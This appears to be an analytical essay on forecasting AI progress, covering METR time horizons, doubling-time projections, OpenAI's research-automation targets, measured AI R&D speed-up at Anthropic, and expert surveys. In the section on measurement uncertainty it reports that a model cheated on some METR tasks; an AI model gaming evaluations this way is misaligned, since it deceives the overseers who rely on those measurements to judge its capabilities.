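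Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and b measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

A 50% horizon of two hours describes a model's average success across two-hour tasks, and its chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would therefore have helped with only some of its failures.

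The horizon also does not depend on how long an agent runs. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. The agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof may have worked for a combined century, but that does not give them a century-long horizon.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a longer one is:

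wait = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

A modest research project can be done in about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, so this estimate uses 500 hours as the target task length. For the current length, 16 hours is a reasonable choice because METR considers measurements above that unreliable with its present tasks. It added this warning in May 2026, when it measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Going from 16 hours to 500 takes about five doublings. At seven months each, they would take just under three years, which gives March 2029.

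A user might want a success rate above 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the same model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the target is 7.3 doublings away at that level of reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Extending a curve through the 50% and 80% horizons gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, but this is a rough guess.

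The doubling time is uncertain too. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's data, argues that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth means doubling every 3.6 months. The essay also expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation and can no longer grow so quickly. The last row of the table allows for a marked slowdown:

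| Doubling time | 500 hours at 50% success | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | November 2027 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 7 months | March 2029 | August 2030 | October 2033 |
| 12 months | April 2031 | September 2033 | March 2039 |

All nine dates come from the same model and the same target. If the target were a year-long project of 2,000 hours, each date would be later by two doubling times.

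A mathematician who can check a proof in Lean may be happy with an AI that succeeds 50% of the time, but a biologist who learns of a failure only after months of laboratory work would want a success rate much closer to 99%.

The starting point has become less certain as models have improved. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take people 16 hours or longer (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR endorsed none of these numbers. With a doubling time of seven months, the gap between the lowest and the highest equals 32 months of progress. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and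 colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

LEAP's panellists have forecast the 80% horizon. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos almost reached that figure before the survey closed. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. Growth from 1.5 hours to eight in 2030 implies a doubling time of 18 to 23 months, about three times the historical one. If the horizon kept growing at the historical rate from Mythos's figure, it would reach eight hours in February 2027. The experts must have expected a sharp slowdown or given the trend very little weight.

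### Horizons in other fields

The tasks behind these figures come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the rising curve as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

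If a field's horizon is a hundred times shorter, its forecast dates fall 6.6 doublings later, or nearly four years at seven months per doubling. This assumes that AI improves as quickly in that field, but we have little reason to expect that in laboratory science, where feedback is much slower than in software.

Like other benchmark tasks, METR's are tidier than real work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The people METR timed knew as little about the project as a new contractor would, so they took longer than a regular employee. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents less than a day of an experienced researcher's work.

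Results can vary widely even within AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference, the process of running a finished model. One average horizon for "AI research" would hide that difference.

### The dates that OpenAI set

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" that systems could make more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but said it could be wrong.

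Ten months later, OpenAI's own agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. That was more than a "very small" discovery, so in mathematics the 2028 forecast came true about two years early. OpenAI had underestimated the progress even though it had seen its unreleased models and research plans. The forecast is harder to judge for other sciences because it did not define "small" or "significant".

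OpenAI also announced in autumn 2025 that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026. It declared the goal met in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

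The September definition sets no success rate and no limit on human help, and OpenAI was the only judge. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. They also still chose what to work on, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, measured how often agents finished delegated tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimates:

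| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures give a rough time horizon for real research work if we treat the first group as three-hour tasks and the second as six-hour tasks, and fit METR's curve to each month. The 50% horizon is about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October, so it doubles every five months. That is a little faster than METR's long-run trend, but the October horizon is only about a seventh of the 16 hours assumed above, as one would expect if everyday research is messier than METR's tasks.

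If the horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach about 25 hours in March 2028, and agents would finish half of the tasks that take a researcher three working days. That would be very useful, but most people would expect more from an automated researcher, so OpenAI's target seems to require either faster progress or a looser definition of the term.

The calculation uses two points for each month. OpenAI also warned that researchers had changed which tasks they delegated. If they learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, success rates would rise even with the same model.

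An AI can also finish a task and get it wrong. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. People found those mistakes quickly because the arguments were public and many of the proofs had formal versions. By contrast, checking an agent's choice of training method may take weeks of computation.

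### The speed-up at Anthropic

An AI system that improves AI research would help build its own successor, which could accelerate progress. METR looked for signs of this acceleration in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

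*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of this acceleration came from AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. The pace rose by 0.9 times the historical rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate.

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, had not expected this. In August its most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group defines that arrival as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance. After reading METR's report, every author forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows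 development.

The group compared several ways of estimating the date. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gains gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. These methods are less independent than they look, because most of the data comes from one company over a single year.

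METR's evidence also lacks a comparison group of researchers working without AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check how much the conclusion depends on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

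Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. A large revision is justified when well-informed forecasters are all wrong in the same direction. But Lifland's group moved its dates by more than a year within three months, largely because of one report, and it could move them back after another.

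### From 2027 to 2050

LEAP's panel is far more cautious. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert in spring 2026 expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and the American public in August for *The AI expectations gap*. The survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, and employed adults expected 28%.

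The two groups largely agreed on how the economy would respond. In both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The groups disagreed mostly about what AI would be able to do. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, which should help them forecast, but they also have careers and shares that depend on rapid progress.

Prominent individuals differ almost as much. Demis Hassabis was reported in October 2026 to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, largely because of AI's results in mathematics, Patel changed his forecast and said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Two weeks later,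 in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that progress would be much faster, with AI better than any human expert before 2029.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company prefers AI researchers to the best human team | 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers | About 2028 |
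| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Anthropic's staff | Capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
| LEAP's superforecasters | Outperforms strong professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2047 |
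| LEAP's experts | The same | 2050 |

Some of this range exists because the forecasts concern different milestones. A Nobel-level discovery takes one great result, and a system could produce it while being very bad at most office jobs. LEAP's milestone requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The survey percentages also differ from probability estimates because they measure how many people expect an outcome. If 91% of staff expect something, each of them might still think it only 60% likely.

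Different definitions don't explain the whole range of estimates, because forecasters also disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level of ability. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. LEAP's milestone is easier than that, yet its median expert gave it only about a 20% chance by 2039.

Timing accounts for part of the gap, since LEAP's panellists answered in April and May, before the summer and autumn results. Their record on benchmarks is another reason to think their dates are too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost as soon as the survey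 closed, but that was only five of the 15 problems, and other models had already solved three between them.

### How the question changes the answer

The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from surveys of people who publish at AI conferences. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked one randomly chosen group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

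An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and had named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. That may have made full automation seem more remote. By comparison, the date for tasks had moved only 13 years since the previous survey in 2022, even though ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

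Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They asked some respondents for the year by which the chance would be 50%, and others for the chance by a fixed year. Respondents given a fixed year tended to make later forecasts. A forecaster with a consistent distribution in mind would give matching answers to both questions, so many respondents were probably forming an opinion as they answered.

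LEAP asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030, as the best description of events. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported these shares as though they were probabilities, but the two can be very different. A panellist who is certain that progress will be borderline, with half the panel choosing "moderate" and half "rapid", should answer 50% for each despite having no doubt about what will happen. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

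### Each expert's doubt and the panel's disagreement

A spread of forecasts combines two things. Each expert is unsure, and the experts also differ from one another. If every expert gives a full distribution, one can separate the two:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central forecasts

If one expert's forecast centres on 2035 and another's on 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years, then each forecast has a variance of 25. The two centres are each five years from their mean of 2040, so the variance between the forecasts is also 25. The combined variance is 50, which gives a standard deviation of about seven years.

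LEAP's panel resembles this example. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all questions, roughly half of the total variation came from individual experts' own uncertainty and roughly half from disagreement between experts.

A chart showing only each expert's best guess therefore leaves out the half of the variance that comes from each expert's own uncertainty. If debate led all the experts to agree on 2040 but left each as unsure as before, the standard deviation would fall only from seven years to five. The experts may also be underestimating their own uncertainty, since forecasters of mathematics and of speed-ups in AI research have repeatedly seen results they had thought very unlikely.

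### Can AI tell which ideas will work?

Task length measures how well an agent carries out work that somebody has already chosen. Researchers also have to choose which ideas to test, because most ideas fail and testing them takes time and money. Lifland and colleagues call this skill research taste, and their forecast dates depend heavily on how fast AI acquires it.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test of scientific foresight. Wu, Lu and colleagues took 4,760 advances in eight disciplines from January 2024 to March 2026 and turned each into questions about whether it would happen, which approach would work, how to design a solution, and when the result would appear. They tested six models and gave separate scores for events after each model's training data ended.

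The models were best at choosing the successful approach from four options. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models did far worse when they had to propose an approach. GPT-5.4's proposals were detailed and fairly practical but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resembling what the scientists had done. No model was more than 53% accurate at predicting whether an advance would happen at all, while answering "no" every time would have been 57% accurate.

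That last result is weaker evidence about foresight than it seems, because GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on questions about events before its training cutoff, whose answers were already public. Many of the questions depend on small details, such as whether a drug would prolong pain relief in mice or leave it unchanged, and a model can get these wrong without being bad at judging research in general.

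All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months in GPT-5.4's case. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted a finding about opioid receptors for November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025. Human forecasts of olympiad medals were also too late, but the design of this test makes some lateness almost inevitable. Every date question concerns an advance that had happened by March 2026, so the sample leaves out early forecasts of advances that still haven't happened. A forecaster who sensibly allows for long delays will therefore be late on average.

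Ai2's *PreScience* (2026) tests the same skill on about 100,000 AI papers. Models have to predict who will work together, which earlier papers a team will build on, what the new paper will contribute, and how many citations it will get. GPT-5's predicted abstracts scored about 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the real ones. A count of how often two people had published together predicted future collaborations better than any of the more complex methods. The papers later cited most were the hardest to predict.

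Ai2 then chained the four steps together to simulate a year of AI research. Each simulated paper was about as different from earlier work as a real one, but the papers grew more alike over the year. The simulated teams and reading lists were more varied than real ones, so the growing similarity came from the step in which the model invents the contribution. A laboratory that ran thousands of copies of one model might likewise explore fewer ideas than its number of agents suggests.

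Neither test can show that a model's own ideas are bad, because both measure agreement with what people did, and an agent might find a better approach that nobody tried. Wen, Si and colleagues came closer to the practical question in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They gave a model two research ideas with the same purpose, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which had done better in experiments. Unmodified models, including o3, did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on about 6,000 such pairs and given a tool for looking up papers was right 77% of the time.

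On ideas from language processing, the trained system scored 64% and human experts scored 49%, which is about chance. This matters for interpreting CUSP, because a model that performs at chance may be no worse than the people it would replace. The result also suggests that models can learn this skill from records of past experiments, and AI companies have enormous private collections of such records. The system's accuracy on unpublished ideas was about 64%, so some of its success on published ones may have depended on similarities to known work.

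In November, OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Poor judgement also matters less when trying an idea takes little time and money. If one idea in 20 works, an agent that picks at random needs 20 attempts on average, and one whose choices work twice as often needs 10. A company can pay for the 10 extra attempts when it wants a proof that a computer can check, but not when it wants a new drug, because one attempt can take years of trials.
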